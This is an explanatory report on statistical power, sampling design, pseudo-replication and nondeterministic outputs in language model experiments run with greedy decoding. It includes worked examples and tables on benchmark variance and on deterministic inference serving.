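# Statistical power and sampling design in language model experiments with greedy decoding

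## Greedy decoding, prompts and statistical power: the basics

Greedy decoding is a way of producing text from a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of writing to predict what comes next. At each step, the software adds to the text the word, or piece of a word, to which the model assigns the highest probability. Researchers often use greedy decoding in experiments because the same prompt should then give the same answer every time, and anyone with the same model can check the result.

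Statistical power, a concept long used in medicine and psychology, is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. It matters for greedy decoding when someone uses a model's fixed answers to support a general claim, such as that one model answers legal questions more accurately than another or that a certain phrase in the prompt improves the answers.

### From a prompt to an answer

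A prompt is the text that a person gives to the model. Software splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. These scores, or logits, can be any real number. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum, so the probabilities are all positive and add up to one.

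The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example of predicting the word after "So long and thanks for" from a vocabulary reduced to four words. Logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that".

The software still has to pick one token. Random sampling uses the probabilities unchanged, so "all" comes up 44% of the time. Temperature is a number that the software divides every logit by before applying softmax. A temperature below 1 makes the most likely token even more likely, while a temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. In the textbook's example, the probability of "all" rises to 59% at a temperature of 0.5 and to 95% at 0.1. At 10, the four words are almost equally likely.

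Suppose that a model answering a multiple-choice question gives "B" a probability of 0.55 and "C" a probability of 0.45. At temperature 1, a hundred attempts would produce B about 55 times. At temperature 0.5 the probability of B rises to 0.60, at 0.1 it is 0.88, and at 0.01 the chance of seeing C is roughly one in 500 million. At exactly zero, dividing by the temperature is undefined, so the software takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. All hundred attempts then give B, just as they would if B had a probability of 0.99, so the output doesn't show that the two answers were nearly tied. If a small change to the prompt moved B from 0.55 to 0.49, all hundred answers would switch to C.

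Jurafsky and Martin point out that greedy decoding produces generic and repetitive text in ordinary conversation, and most applications sample instead. That drawback hardly matters when the answer is a single letter. Greedy decoding appeals to experimenters because it is deterministic, so in principle the same model and context always yield the same string. In practice, *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) reports identical prompts that led to different outputs at temperature zero, and some newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 according to OpenRouter, ignore the temperature setting.

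### A running example

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether adding a sentence to the prompt, such as "Read every option before you answer", changes a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about computer science. The researcher has 100 questions. One of them, which Jurafsky and Martin reproduce from the widely used MMLU test, asks for the output of "a" + "ab" in Python. The correct answer is "aab", and the other options are "ab", "a ab" and an error.

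| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Item | One test question or scenario | The Python question, one of 100 |
| Template | The fixed wording and format around the items | A line announcing multiple-choice questions, then the question, four lettered options and the word "Answer:" |
| Ordering | One arrangement of the answer options or worked examples | "aab" in position B; moving it to D gives another ordering, and four options allow 24 |
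| Condition | One of the versions under comparison | The prompt with the added sentence, or the prompt without it |
| Run | One submission of one exact prompt | Sending the Python question once, in one template, ordering and condition |

With 100 items in each of two conditions, the simplest design uses one template and one ordering, for a total of 200 prompts. Using three templates and four orderings gives 2,400 different prompts. Submitting the original 200 prompts twelve times each also produces 2,400 answers, but under greedy decoding 2,200 of those should be copies.

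### The standard error of a score

Suppose the model gets 72 of the 100 items right without the added sentence. If each right answer scores 1 and each wrong answer scores 0, the mean score is 0.72, which is the accuracy. The standard deviation measures how far individual scores typically lie from their mean. For scores of 1 and 0, it is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the mean. Here that is √(0.72 × 0.28), or about 0.45.

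Researchers usually want to know how well the model handles questions of this kind, not just these 100. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore proposes treating the questions as a random draw from a very large, unseen population, which Anthropic's plain-language summary of the same work, *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), calls a "question universe". The quantity of interest is the model's accuracy across that whole universe, and 72% is an estimate of it. Another 100 questions from it might have produced 69% or 77%.

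The standard error puts a number on this luck of the draw. It is the standard deviation that the estimate would show if the researcher repeated the entire study many times, with new items each time. Nobody has to do the repeating. When the items are independent of one another, dividing the standard deviation of the scores by the square root of the number of items gives a good approximation:

standard error = √(0.72 × 0.28 / 100) = √0.002016 ≈ 0.045

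That is 4.5 percentage points. Larger samples stray less from the population they come from, as *Statistical Rigor and the Perils of Chance* (2016) explains for biomedical research, but because of the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many items. The standard error would be 2.2 points with 400 items and 1.1 points with 1,600.

A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. In the example, the interval is 63% to 81%, which is wide enough to cover both a mediocre model and a rather good one. The "95%" means that if many researchers each drew 100 questions and calculated an interval this way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true accuracy.

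### Is the difference significant?

Now the researcher adds the sentence, and the model gets 78 items right. Since both conditions use the same items, it is natural to compare them item by item. Suppose the sentence turned ten wrong answers into right ones, turned four right answers into wrong ones and left the other 86 unchanged. Each item then has a difference of 1, −1 or 0, and the mean difference is 6 percentage points. As before, dividing the standard deviation by the square root of 100 gives the standard error, which is about 3.7 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to +13 points.

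A significance test calculates how often the choice of items alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed if the sentence made no difference to accuracy across the question universe. By convention, researchers call a result significant if this would happen less than 5% of the time, which in practice means that the estimate lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Here that threshold is about 7.3 points. The observed 6 points fall short, since chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. This doesn't show that the sentence is useless, because a true benefit of 10 points would also fit the data.

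Many published differences are not statistically significant. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for significance tests, reanalysed a public comparison of several models. A third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

A test of this kind can go wrong in two ways. If the sentence has no effect in general but happens to suit these 100 items so well that the gap passes the threshold, the result is a false positive. The 5% convention limits how often that happens when there is no effect. If the sentence does help in general but the gap on these items stays below the threshold, the result is a false negative. Power is the probability of getting a significant result if the sentence has a true effect of a stated size, which equals one minus the false-negative rate.

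Power must be stated for a particular effect size, because the same experiment can have high power for a large effect and almost none for a small one. Researchers usually aim for 80% power. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, note that a normally distributed estimate has 80% power when the true effect is 2.8 standard errors from zero. With a standard error of 3.7 points, the experiment would reach 80% power only if the added sentence improved accuracy by more than 10 points, which few single sentences are likely to do.

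### What low power does

Experiments with low power often miss real effects. If the sentence truly adds 3.7 points, exactly one standard error, power is 17%, so about five in six researchers who ran this experiment would find nothing significant.

Safety tests can also have too little power to detect real improvements. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) simulated a comparison in which one model gives harmful answers 1% of the time and an improved model does so half as often. Across eight test suites, the power to detect that improvement ranged from 14.9% with 250 prompts to 59.3% with 2,100. A developer who had halved the rate of harmful answers would usually be unable to show it on the smaller suites.

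Low power also tends to make significant results overstate the true effect. In the running example, only a gap of at least 7.3 points counts as significant. If the true gap is 3.7 points, every significant estimate in the right direction must be at least about twice the true gap. Studies get such estimates when the items they sampled happen to favor the sentence more than items in general do.

Gelman and Carlin call the average overstatement among significant results the exaggeration ratio. Applied to the example, their approach gives these figures:

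| True effect, in standard errors | True effect in the example | Power | Exaggeration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 10.4 points | 80% | 1.12 |
| 2 | 7.4 points | about 50% | 1.4 |
| 1 | 3.7 points | 17% | 2.5 |
| 0.65 | 2.4 points | 10% | 3.7 |

At 80% power the overstatement is slight, but it grows quickly below 50%. Below about 10%, there is also a risk that a significant result points in the wrong direction.

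Gelman and Carlin use the example of a 2007 finding that the most attractive parents have more daughters. Among 2,972 survey respondents, 56% of the first-born children of the most attractive group were girls, against 48% in the other groups, a statistically significant difference of 8 points with a standard error of 3.3. But the wider literature on human births suggests that any true difference is well under 1 point. Even if it were a full point, a significant result from this study would overstate the effect eightfold on average and would have the wrong sign 19% of the time. The sample of nearly 3,000 people, though respectable by most standards, was far too small for an effect of that size.

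Researchers can measure the exaggeration by drawing small samples from a large dataset and comparing the results with the whole. *Sample size critically shapes the reliability of EEG case–control findings in psychiatry* (2026) did this with recordings of brain activity. With samples of 30, power averaged about 10%, and 98.6% of the significant features had effect sizes more than five times those in the full dataset. These effect sizes are shares of variance, which depend on the square of a difference, so the differences themselves would be inflated less, though still more than twofold.

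Low power also makes a significant result more likely to be false. Imagine that researchers test 100 different added sentences, of which 20 change accuracy and 80 have no effect. With a 5% threshold, about 4 of the 80 ineffective sentences will produce significant results. At 80% power, the researchers also detect 16 of the 20 real effects, so about a fifth of their significant results are false. At 20% power, they detect only 4 real effects, so about half are false.

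*Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* (2022) gives the general formula. If *R* is the ratio of real effects to absent ones among everything tested, the share of significant results that are true is (power × *R*) / (power × *R* + 0.05). The reader of a single paper seldom knows *R*. For speculative ideas about prompts, *R* may well be lower than in this example, which would reduce the share of true results further.

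### An error bar on a fixed answer

This arithmetic assumes that the study could have come out differently. Greedy decoding seems to rule that out, and some researchers have concluded that it does. *DINGO* (2025), which introduces a method for constraining the output of a type of language model, answers no to a checklist question about error bars and statistical significance, on the grounds that greedy decoding is deterministic and "the results will not change between runs".

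*Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) also used greedy decoding for its main results, and it did report 95% confidence intervals. One of its test sets has 229 yes-or-no questions, of which a small unmodified model answered 58.5% correctly. The standard error formula gives a margin of about 6.4 points on either side of that score. On another set, with 1,319 arithmetic problems and a score of 34.2%, the margin is 2.6 points. A second run of the same prompts should return the same answer to every question, so these intervals reflect the limited number of test questions, not variation between runs.

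## What variance means when the output is fixed

The variance of a result describes how much it would change if someone repeated the procedure, so it depends on which parts of the procedure could have been different. Under greedy decoding, the variance between runs of one prompt is zero, apart from technical differences that sometimes change an output. But the score can still vary with the choice of items, the wording of the template and the order of the answer options.

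*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example with no randomness in the answers. Two models answer the same 100 true-or-false items, and each always gives the same answer to the same item. Model A gets 50 right and model B gets 52. If A can answer half of all such items, its number of correct answers in a fresh draw of 100 has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 5. The choice of items could easily produce a two-item lead by chance, so B is not reliably better.

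### Variance between items and variance between runs

Miller separates the two sources by writing the score on item *i* as *s*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ + *ε*ᵢ. Here *x*ᵢ is the expected score, the model's average over infinitely many runs of that item, and *ε*ᵢ is a single run's random deviation from that average, with mean zero and variance σᵢ². If a model answers an item correctly in 70% of runs, *x*ᵢ is 0.7. Then *ε*ᵢ is +0.3 when the answer is right and −0.7 when it is wrong, and σᵢ² is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

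For *n* independent items with one run each, the variance of the mean score is

Var(mean) = (Var(*x*) + E[σᵢ²]) / *n*

The left side is the square of the standard error. Var(*x*) measures how much the expected scores differ from item to item, and it is large when some items are easy for the model and others are hard. E[σᵢ²] is the variance between runs, averaged over the items. Both terms are divided by *n*, so adding items reduces the variance from both sources.

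Greedy decoding sets E[σᵢ²] to zero, leaving only Var(*x*). Every expected score is then 0 or 1, so Var(*x*) equals *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of items the model answers correctly. The standard error of 4.5 percentage points in the running example therefore came entirely from the choice of items.

The formula has no term for templates or orderings. In a study with one template and one ordering, *x*ᵢ is the expected score on item *i* in that exact format. Expected scores could differ in another format, and the difference can't be estimated from the study's data.

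### What lowering the temperature does

A researcher who samples at temperature 1 can reduce the variance between runs by submitting each item *K* times and averaging the scores. This divides E[σᵢ²] by *K* but does not change Var(*x*). Miller works through an example where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread uniformly from 0 to 1 across items.

If *x* is distributed uniformly from 0 to 1 across items, Var(*x*) is 1/12. The variance between runs of an item with chance *x* is *x*(1 − *x*), which averages 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 over the uniform distribution. With one run per item, the total variance is 1/12 + 1/6 = 1/4. Using two runs per item cuts this total by a third, four runs by half, and six runs by five ninths. No number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds, because extra runs don't reduce the 1/12 between items.

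Now suppose that these are true-or-false items, which the model answers in one token, and the researcher switches to greedy decoding. The model now always succeeds on items where its chance of success was above one half and always fails on items where it was below. Half of the expected scores are now 1 and the other half are 0, so Var(*x*) triples to 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The variance between runs drops from 1/6 to zero, so the total variance is 1/4, the same as for a single sampled run.

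| Procedure | Variance between items | Variance between runs | Total | Standard error with 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run at temperature 1 | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 5.0 points |
| Average of four runs at temperature 1 | 1/12 | 1/24 | 1/8 | 3.5 points |
| Average of very many runs at temperature 1 | 1/12 | close to 0 | 1/12 | 2.9 points |
| Greedy decoding, any number of runs | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 5.0 points |

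Greedy decoding is no more precise here than one sampled run, and it loses the reduction in variance that would come from averaging over several runs. The two totals match because the total variance for scores of 0 and 1 is always *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the mean score, however it divides between items and runs. If greedy decoding doesn't change the mean, it can only move variance from runs to items.

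Wang found something similar in real tests, comparing pairs of models at two temperatures on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code. At temperature 0.8 most of the variance was between runs, and at 0.2 most of it was between items, but the total variance was about the same.

When the answer is a single token and the software reports probabilities, a single run can give the researcher the same benefit as an unlimited number of runs. The probability that the model assigns to the correct answer is *x*ᵢ, so using it as the score removes the variance between runs and leaves Var(*x*) at 1/12. This doesn't work when the model reasons in text before answering.

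Lowering the temperature can also change the score. In Miller's second example, the chance of a correct answer is spread uniformly across items from 1/3 to 1. At temperature 1, the expected score is the midpoint, 2/3, and the variance between items is (2/3)²/12, or 1/27. Under greedy decoding, the model correctly answers every item whose chance is above 1/2, which is three quarters of the items. The expected score therefore rises to 3/4, and the variance between items grows about fivefold, to 3/16. The paper prints "p=1/4" for the greedy case, but an expected score of 3/4 requires *p* = 3/4, though the variance is the same for either value.

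In this example, a single sampled run has a total variance of 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9, slightly more than the 3/16 under greedy decoding. With 100 items, greedy decoding would lower the standard error from 4.7 to 4.3 points but raise the expected score by 8.3 points, from 2/3 to 3/4. Averaging many sampled runs would lower the standard error to 1.9 points and leave the expected score at 2/3. If the researcher wants to know how the model performs at temperature 1, adding items won't correct the greedy estimate, because it only narrows the interval around 3/4.

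Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature to reduce variance, unless the study is about how the model behaves at the lower temperature. If a researcher wants to know how the model performs under greedy decoding, 3/4 is the correct answer.

### Why copies of an answer add no evidence

Suppose a researcher gives a model one moral dilemma, 100 times with an added sentence in the prompt and 100 times without it. Under greedy decoding, the model answers "yes" every time with the sentence and "no" every time without it. The researcher then applies Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two proportions. The test's p-value is the probability of a split at least this extreme if the sentence made no difference and the 200 answers had fallen into the two groups at random. The usual threshold for significance is 0.05.

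With three runs in each condition, the p-value is 0.1. It falls to 0.03 with four runs, 0.00001 with ten and about 2 × 10⁻⁵⁹ with 100. Yet the researcher still knows only the answer to one prompt with the sentence and the answer to the same prompt without it. Anyone who counts the runs as separate observations can reach any significance level by adding more runs.

Ecologists met this problem in their computer simulations. *Ecologists should not use statistical significance tests to interpret simulation model results*, by White, Rassweiler and colleagues, describes a simulation of a rocky reef that compared three formulas for how lobsters hunt. With nearly 24,000 simulated outcomes, the p-value was below 10⁻¹⁵. The researchers who ran the simulation conceded that this reflected the number of outcomes, and they concluded from the results that the choice of formula mattered little. Their simulations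 started from different random conditions, so each added some information, whereas a second greedy run of the same prompt adds none.

Pseudo-replication is counting repeated measurements of one unit as if they were independent units. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) explains that measuring ten unrelated people gives ten pieces of information about a population's average height, while measuring one person ten times gives only one. Lazic also simulates measuring two rats ten times each to test whether the average for all rats differs from 50, which is the true value in the simulation. Treating the 20 measurements as independent gives a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ and a 95% confidence interval of 32.9 to 40.2, which misses the true value. Using one average per rat gives a p-value of 0.287 and an interval of −46 to 119, which is too wide to be useful but correctly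 reflects a sample of two rats.

The same thing can happen in a study with many items. In the running example, the added sentence raised accuracy by 6 points on 100 items, with a standard error of 3.7 points and a p-value of about 0.10. If the researcher submits every prompt twice and counts 200 differences, the apparent standard error falls to 2.6 points and the p-value to 0.02, which is significant. With ten copies, the p-value is about three in ten million. The estimate is still 6 points and still comes from the same 14 items whose answers changed. The researcher can avoid this error by reducing the runs to one score per item before calculating the standard error, either by averaging sampled runs or by keeping one greedy run.

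Psychologists can easily mistake a model's responses for those of separate people. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, Lin (2027) describes a common error in which researchers analyze 1,000 responses from one model as 1,000 independent participants, which makes the confidence intervals far too narrow. Responses to one prompt at temperature 1 may be independent draws from that model's range of answers, but they all come from the same trained network. In Lin's view, a model is neither a single participant nor a population of participants, so researchers have to justify their statistical assumptions afresh.

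Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, distinguishes the unit of observation, which is one response to one item, from the experimental unit, which is the smallest thing that the researcher samples or manipulates independently. The experimental unit depends on the design. In a comparison of several models it is the model, and in a comparison of wordings for one model it is the prompt. Twenty runs of each of five models thus give 100 observations but only five experimental units for a claim about models in general. Researchers should plan their sample size around the experimental units. Lin adds that temperature zero leaves other sources of error untested, such as changes in prompt wording or model updates.

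Extra runs can mislead even when their outputs differ. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) examines the use of models to simulate people's survey answers. Generating more answers reduces the simulation's noise but not the gap between the model and real people, so a large simulated sample can produce a narrow confidence interval around the wrong value.

### Does a fixed benchmark need an error bar?

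The argument so far assumes that the items are a sample from something larger, and there is a serious objection to that assumption. A benchmark is a published set of test items that is the same for everyone who uses it. Nobody drew its items at random, and nobody can list the "question universe" they supposedly came from. If the benchmark is the whole population, the researcher has tested every item in it, and the score has no sampling error.

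Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) raise a similar doubt about work in economics in *Sampling-based vs. Design-based Uncertainty in Regression Analysis*. They observe that researchers commonly assume a random sample from a large population even when they would struggle to say what that population is. The paper's alternative also includes uncertainty about what would have happened under a different treatment. In a medical trial, for example, each patient gets either the drug or the placebo, so half of the possible outcomes stay unknown even if the trial includes everyone who has the disease.

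With greedy decoding, the researcher can also remove this uncertainty by submitting every item both with and without the added sentence and observing both outcomes. The sentence raised accuracy by exactly 6 points on these 100 items, in this template and ordering, so that figure needs no error bar.

The objection is correct for that statement, but most researchers want to make a different one. *New Report*, a summary that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact items in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the broader universe of similar items. Each needs its own method for calculating uncertainty. In the running example under greedy decoding, benchmark accuracy without the sentence is 72%, with an interval of zero width. The estimate of generalized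 accuracy is also 72%, but its interval runs from 63% to 81%.

Which quantity matters depends on the claim. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) treats the benchmark as the target when someone reports performance on a published test or audits a fixed collection of items. Repeating the evaluation would use the same items, so the differences between them are not sampling noise. Wang gives the example of a driving theory test with public questions, where a learner needs to know only those answers. Another example is a famous open problem, where nobody would dismiss a model's solution because the sample size was one.

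Few experiments on prompts are like that. Someone who recommends adding "Read every option before you answer" expects it to help on future items that are not in the benchmark. The advice therefore depends on the sentence's effect on items in general, and the 95% confidence interval for that effect, −1 to +13 points, includes zero. Similarly, NIST points out that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

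Whether repeated measurements are pseudo-replicates depends on the claim in the same way. Jordan (2018), in *Population sampling affects pseudoreplication*, considers an experiment that repeatedly applies two treatments to the same mouse. Each measurement can count as an independent sample if the study concerns only that mouse, but not if it concerns mice in general. By this reasoning, 100 sampled runs of one prompt are good evidence about how a model responds to that prompt but very poor evidence about how it responds to prompts of that kind.

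The objection is still partly right. Benchmark items are rarely a random sample from a well-defined population, but an interval for generalized accuracy treats them as one. The interval accounts for chance in the choice of items, but not for systematic differences between the benchmark and the items people care about. For instance, if the designers kept only items that an older model had failed, adding more items chosen the same way would not make the benchmark representative.

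### How much repeated runs can buy

When the temperature is above zero, repeated runs carry some information, and researchers can measure how much. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a website of automatically judged programming exercises. They used two templates and ran each prompt five times, for a total of 15,840 runs, mostly at a temperature of 0.3. The medians that follow exclude two models with inconsistent settings.

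They first checked what happens when a researcher pools all the runs. For one model and one template, 99 items with five runs each give 495 results, and the researcher uses 495 as the sample size in the standard error formula. The resulting interval was about half as wide as it should have been for estimating performance on new items, because the formula counted five runs of one item as five items. It was about twice as wide as it should have been for estimating performance on these 99 items, because the formula treated lasting differences in difficulty as noise between runs.

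The size of the first error depends on the intraclass correlation, *ρ*, the share of total variance that lies between items. Treating *R* runs per item as independent makes the interval too narrow by a factor of √(1 + (*R* − 1)*ρ*). The median *ρ* in the study was 0.744, so five runs give a predicted factor of 1.99, close to the measured 2.05. Under greedy decoding, *ρ* is 1 and the factor is √*R*, so pooling 100 identical runs of each item would make the interval ten times too narrow.

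With correct intervals for new items, the data could not distinguish the models in 12 of the 15 neighboring pairs in the ranking, including the pairs among the top three.

Zhou and colleagues then calculated the most that repetition could achieve. In Miller's notation, a single run per item has a variance proportional to Var(*x*) + E[σᵢ²], and endless runs leave only Var(*x*). The ratio of the two is a ceiling on the improvement:

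ceiling = 1 + E[σᵢ²] / Var(*x*)

In Miller's uniform example, the ceiling is 1 + (1/6)/(1/12) = 3. The LeetCode study found much lower ceilings, with a median of 1.34 and a range of 1.05 to 1.71. Since the width of a confidence interval is proportional to the square root of the variance, unlimited repetition would narrow the interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% at most. The ceilings were low because the models were fairly consistent. On average, they passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the items, which left few items where averaging could help.

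Repeating runs can still be worthwhile if new items are expensive. Zhou and colleagues estimate that a second run becomes worthwhile once writing and checking a new item costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a run, and that five runs per item would be best if an item cost about 88 times as much. Two or three runs are enough to estimate the ceiling, which shows whether more runs would help. These figures come from one benchmark at a low temperature, and a test with more items of medium difficulty would have a higher ceiling.

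The ceiling can be far higher for a comparison between two similar models on the same items. Such models tend to fail on the same items, so subtracting one score from the other cancels much of the variance between items, but not the random variation between runs. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, and models that solve about half of them. Without pairing or averaging, a difference between two models must reach about 11 points to be significant. Pairing the scores item by item lowers that to 8 points, as does averaging many runs without pairing. Doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4 points.

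In another of Wang's comparisons, between two versions of a model trained from the same starting point, the standard error due to items was only about a sixth of the standard error due to runs. The ratio of the variances is therefore about 1 to 36, so averaging over runs could reduce the total variance by a factor of at most about 37 and make the interval for the difference up to about six times narrower.

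As the temperature approaches zero, so does E[σᵢ²], and the ceiling falls to 1 for both single scores and paired differences. Running each of the 100 items in the running example ten times with greedy decoding would leave the standard error of the 72% score at 4.5 points, while using the same 1,000 runs on 1,000 different items would reduce it to 1.4 points.

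## Why temperature zero does not always repeat

A second greedy run often differs from the first, although the calculations so far have assumed that the two are identical. Even with the same model and prompt, the server may do the arithmetic in a slightly different order, and a tiny change in a token's score is sometimes enough to change the answer.

### How identical prompts come to differ

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round off whatever doesn't fit. Language models commonly run in a 16-bit format, BF16, in which neighboring numbers between 1 and 2 are about 0.0078 apart. With rounding this coarse, the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1:

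- Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043. Adding 1 makes 1.0043, which is closer to 1.0078 than to 1, so the computer stores 1.0078.
- Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which the computer rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 makes 1.0027, which it also rounds down to 1.

The 32-bit format FP32 gives the same result in both orders here, although its much finer rounding can still affect other sums.

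A model adds up thousands of products to compute each token's score. To save time, the graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum into parts, adds up each part and combines the results. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch. How the programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, split the sums depends partly on the size of the batch. A busy server and a quiet one can therefore add the same numbers in different orders.

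*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, identifies changes in batch size as the main reason the same prompt can get different answers at temperature zero. Multiplying a row of numbers on its own and multiplying it as part of a large batch can give different results for that row. A server that received exactly the same set of requests would return the same answers, but no user controls what other people send. The paper disputes a common explanation, quoted from Yuan and colleagues' paper, that the variation comes from parallel processors finishing their work in an unpredictable order. Repeating one matrix multiplication on a GPU 1,000 times gives exactly the same result each time.

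These differences usually don't change the output, because the most probable token is much more probable than the next. They matter when two tokens are nearly tied. In one pair of runs from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one configuration. On another, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so greedy decoding picked "have" instead. The chosen token becomes part of the context for every later token, so the two answers can continue to diverge.

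Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions of 1,000 tokens each. The most common one appeared 78 times. All the completions were identical for the first 102 tokens, through the words "born on May 11, 1918, in". They diverged at the next token, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

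### How far scores can move

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on test scores. They ran four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with greedy decoding. Two of the four were reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The tests were two sets of mathematics problems, AIME'24 and MATH500, and three sets of programming problems. They ran each model on each test in 12 configurations, one for each combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts (2 and 4) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). They did this in BF16, FP32 and FP16, a 16-bit format with somewhat finer rounding than BF16.

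The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points.

| Model | BF16, AIME'24 | BF16, MATH500 | FP16, AIME'24 | FP16, MATH500 | FP32, AIME'24 | FP32, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 1.04 | 5.74 | 1.12 | 0 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 1.59 | 6.00 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.23 |
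| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0.94 | 1.30 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.13 |

The standard deviation of 9.15 points in the first row is large, but it amounts to fewer than three items, because AIME'24 has only 30 items, each worth 3.3 points. Even if every item were an independent coin toss, the standard deviation would be 9.1 points. The estimate also rests on only 12 scores, and much of the spread came from the setup with four L40S GPUs, where the standard deviation across the three batch sizes was 13.5 points, compared with 3.3 to 5.8 points on the other three setups.

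On MATH500, which has 500 items, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points. The larger number of items alone would reduce this kind of noise about fourfold, from 9.15 to 2.2 points. The rest of the difference may arise because a smaller share of MATH500 problems are at the edge of the model's ability.

These figures apply to attempts to reproduce a score on different equipment. A researcher who keeps the same machine and batch size should see less variation. Using FP32 removes nearly all of the variation, but Yuan and colleagues report that it doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the model's weights in 16 bits and calculates in 32. It needs 34% less memory than full FP32 and is almost as stable.

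### Deterministic serving and its cost

Another solution is to keep the order of addition the same for every batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab replaced the standard kernels with "batch-invariant" ones that do this, all 1,000 Feynman completions were identical. The new kernels were slower in a separate test with a smaller model, where 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

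Researchers who run open models themselves can now turn on a similar mode in two popular serving programs, vLLM and SGLang. In vLLM, the feature is still in beta and may reduce performance, according to the documentation page *Batch Invariance*, which also lists the models that vLLM's developers have tested. In SGLang, users turn the mode on by adding one option when they start the server, according to its documentation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) measured an average slowdown of 34% on two of the three versions of SGLang's attention software. In 50 trials, one test prompt produced up to 18 different outputs in normal mode and a single output in deterministic mode.

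These modes do not guarantee identical arithmetic for every model. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether the logits stayed identical to the last bit when they changed the batch, how the server divided a long prompt, or how it reused earlier calculations. With Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's deterministic mode passed every comparison. With Gemma 3 4B, the deterministic modes of both vLLM and SGLang failed some comparisons of every type. This test is stricter than most experiments need, since a small difference in logits changes the output only when the top tokens are nearly tied. Qin and colleagues also built an alternative system, called Vosti, that passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. It generates text 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's deterministic mode, but it is slower than SGLang's deterministic mode and the normal mode of either program.

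Speed is a bigger problem on a shared server. *LLM-42* (2026) found that making just one of 11 simultaneous requests deterministic reduced the server's total output by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) keeps the faster standard kernels and instead controls the size and shape of their batches, which raised output by 15% to 324% over batch-invariant methods. A researcher with a few thousand short prompts and a private machine can usually accept a slowdown of a third.

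Repeating a whole run exactly does not prove that each answer depends only on its prompt. The answer may also depend on the prompt's position in the run, which a rerun in the same order would not reveal. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* included pairs of tasks with identical prompts at different points in the same run, on a local machine at temperature zero, and only 100 of 180 pairs gave identical raw output. Yet a rerun of another part of the study reproduced all 80 of its task attempts exactly, even with different GPU software.

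### Hosted models that do not use temperature zero

Many experiments use models hosted by companies, so researchers cannot choose the kernels or the batch size. Some of these services no longer offer greedy decoding. *PerfArena* (November 2026), a comparison of models' programming ability, requested temperature zero wherever a provider accepted the setting, but only two of its models, Grok 4.6 and GLM-5.3 Flash, used it.

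A gateway, a service that passes requests on to many providers, can also remove the temperature setting without warning. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which gave language models an economics exam, reports that this happened with OpenAI's reasoning models. Those models don't support the setting, but the requests went through because the gateway had removed it. The gateway OpenRouter documents similar behavior for Claude Opus 4.7.

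| Model and route | What happens to a request for temperature zero | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 and GLM-5.3 Flash | The service uses it | *PerfArena* |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | The service accepts and ignores it | *PerfArena* |
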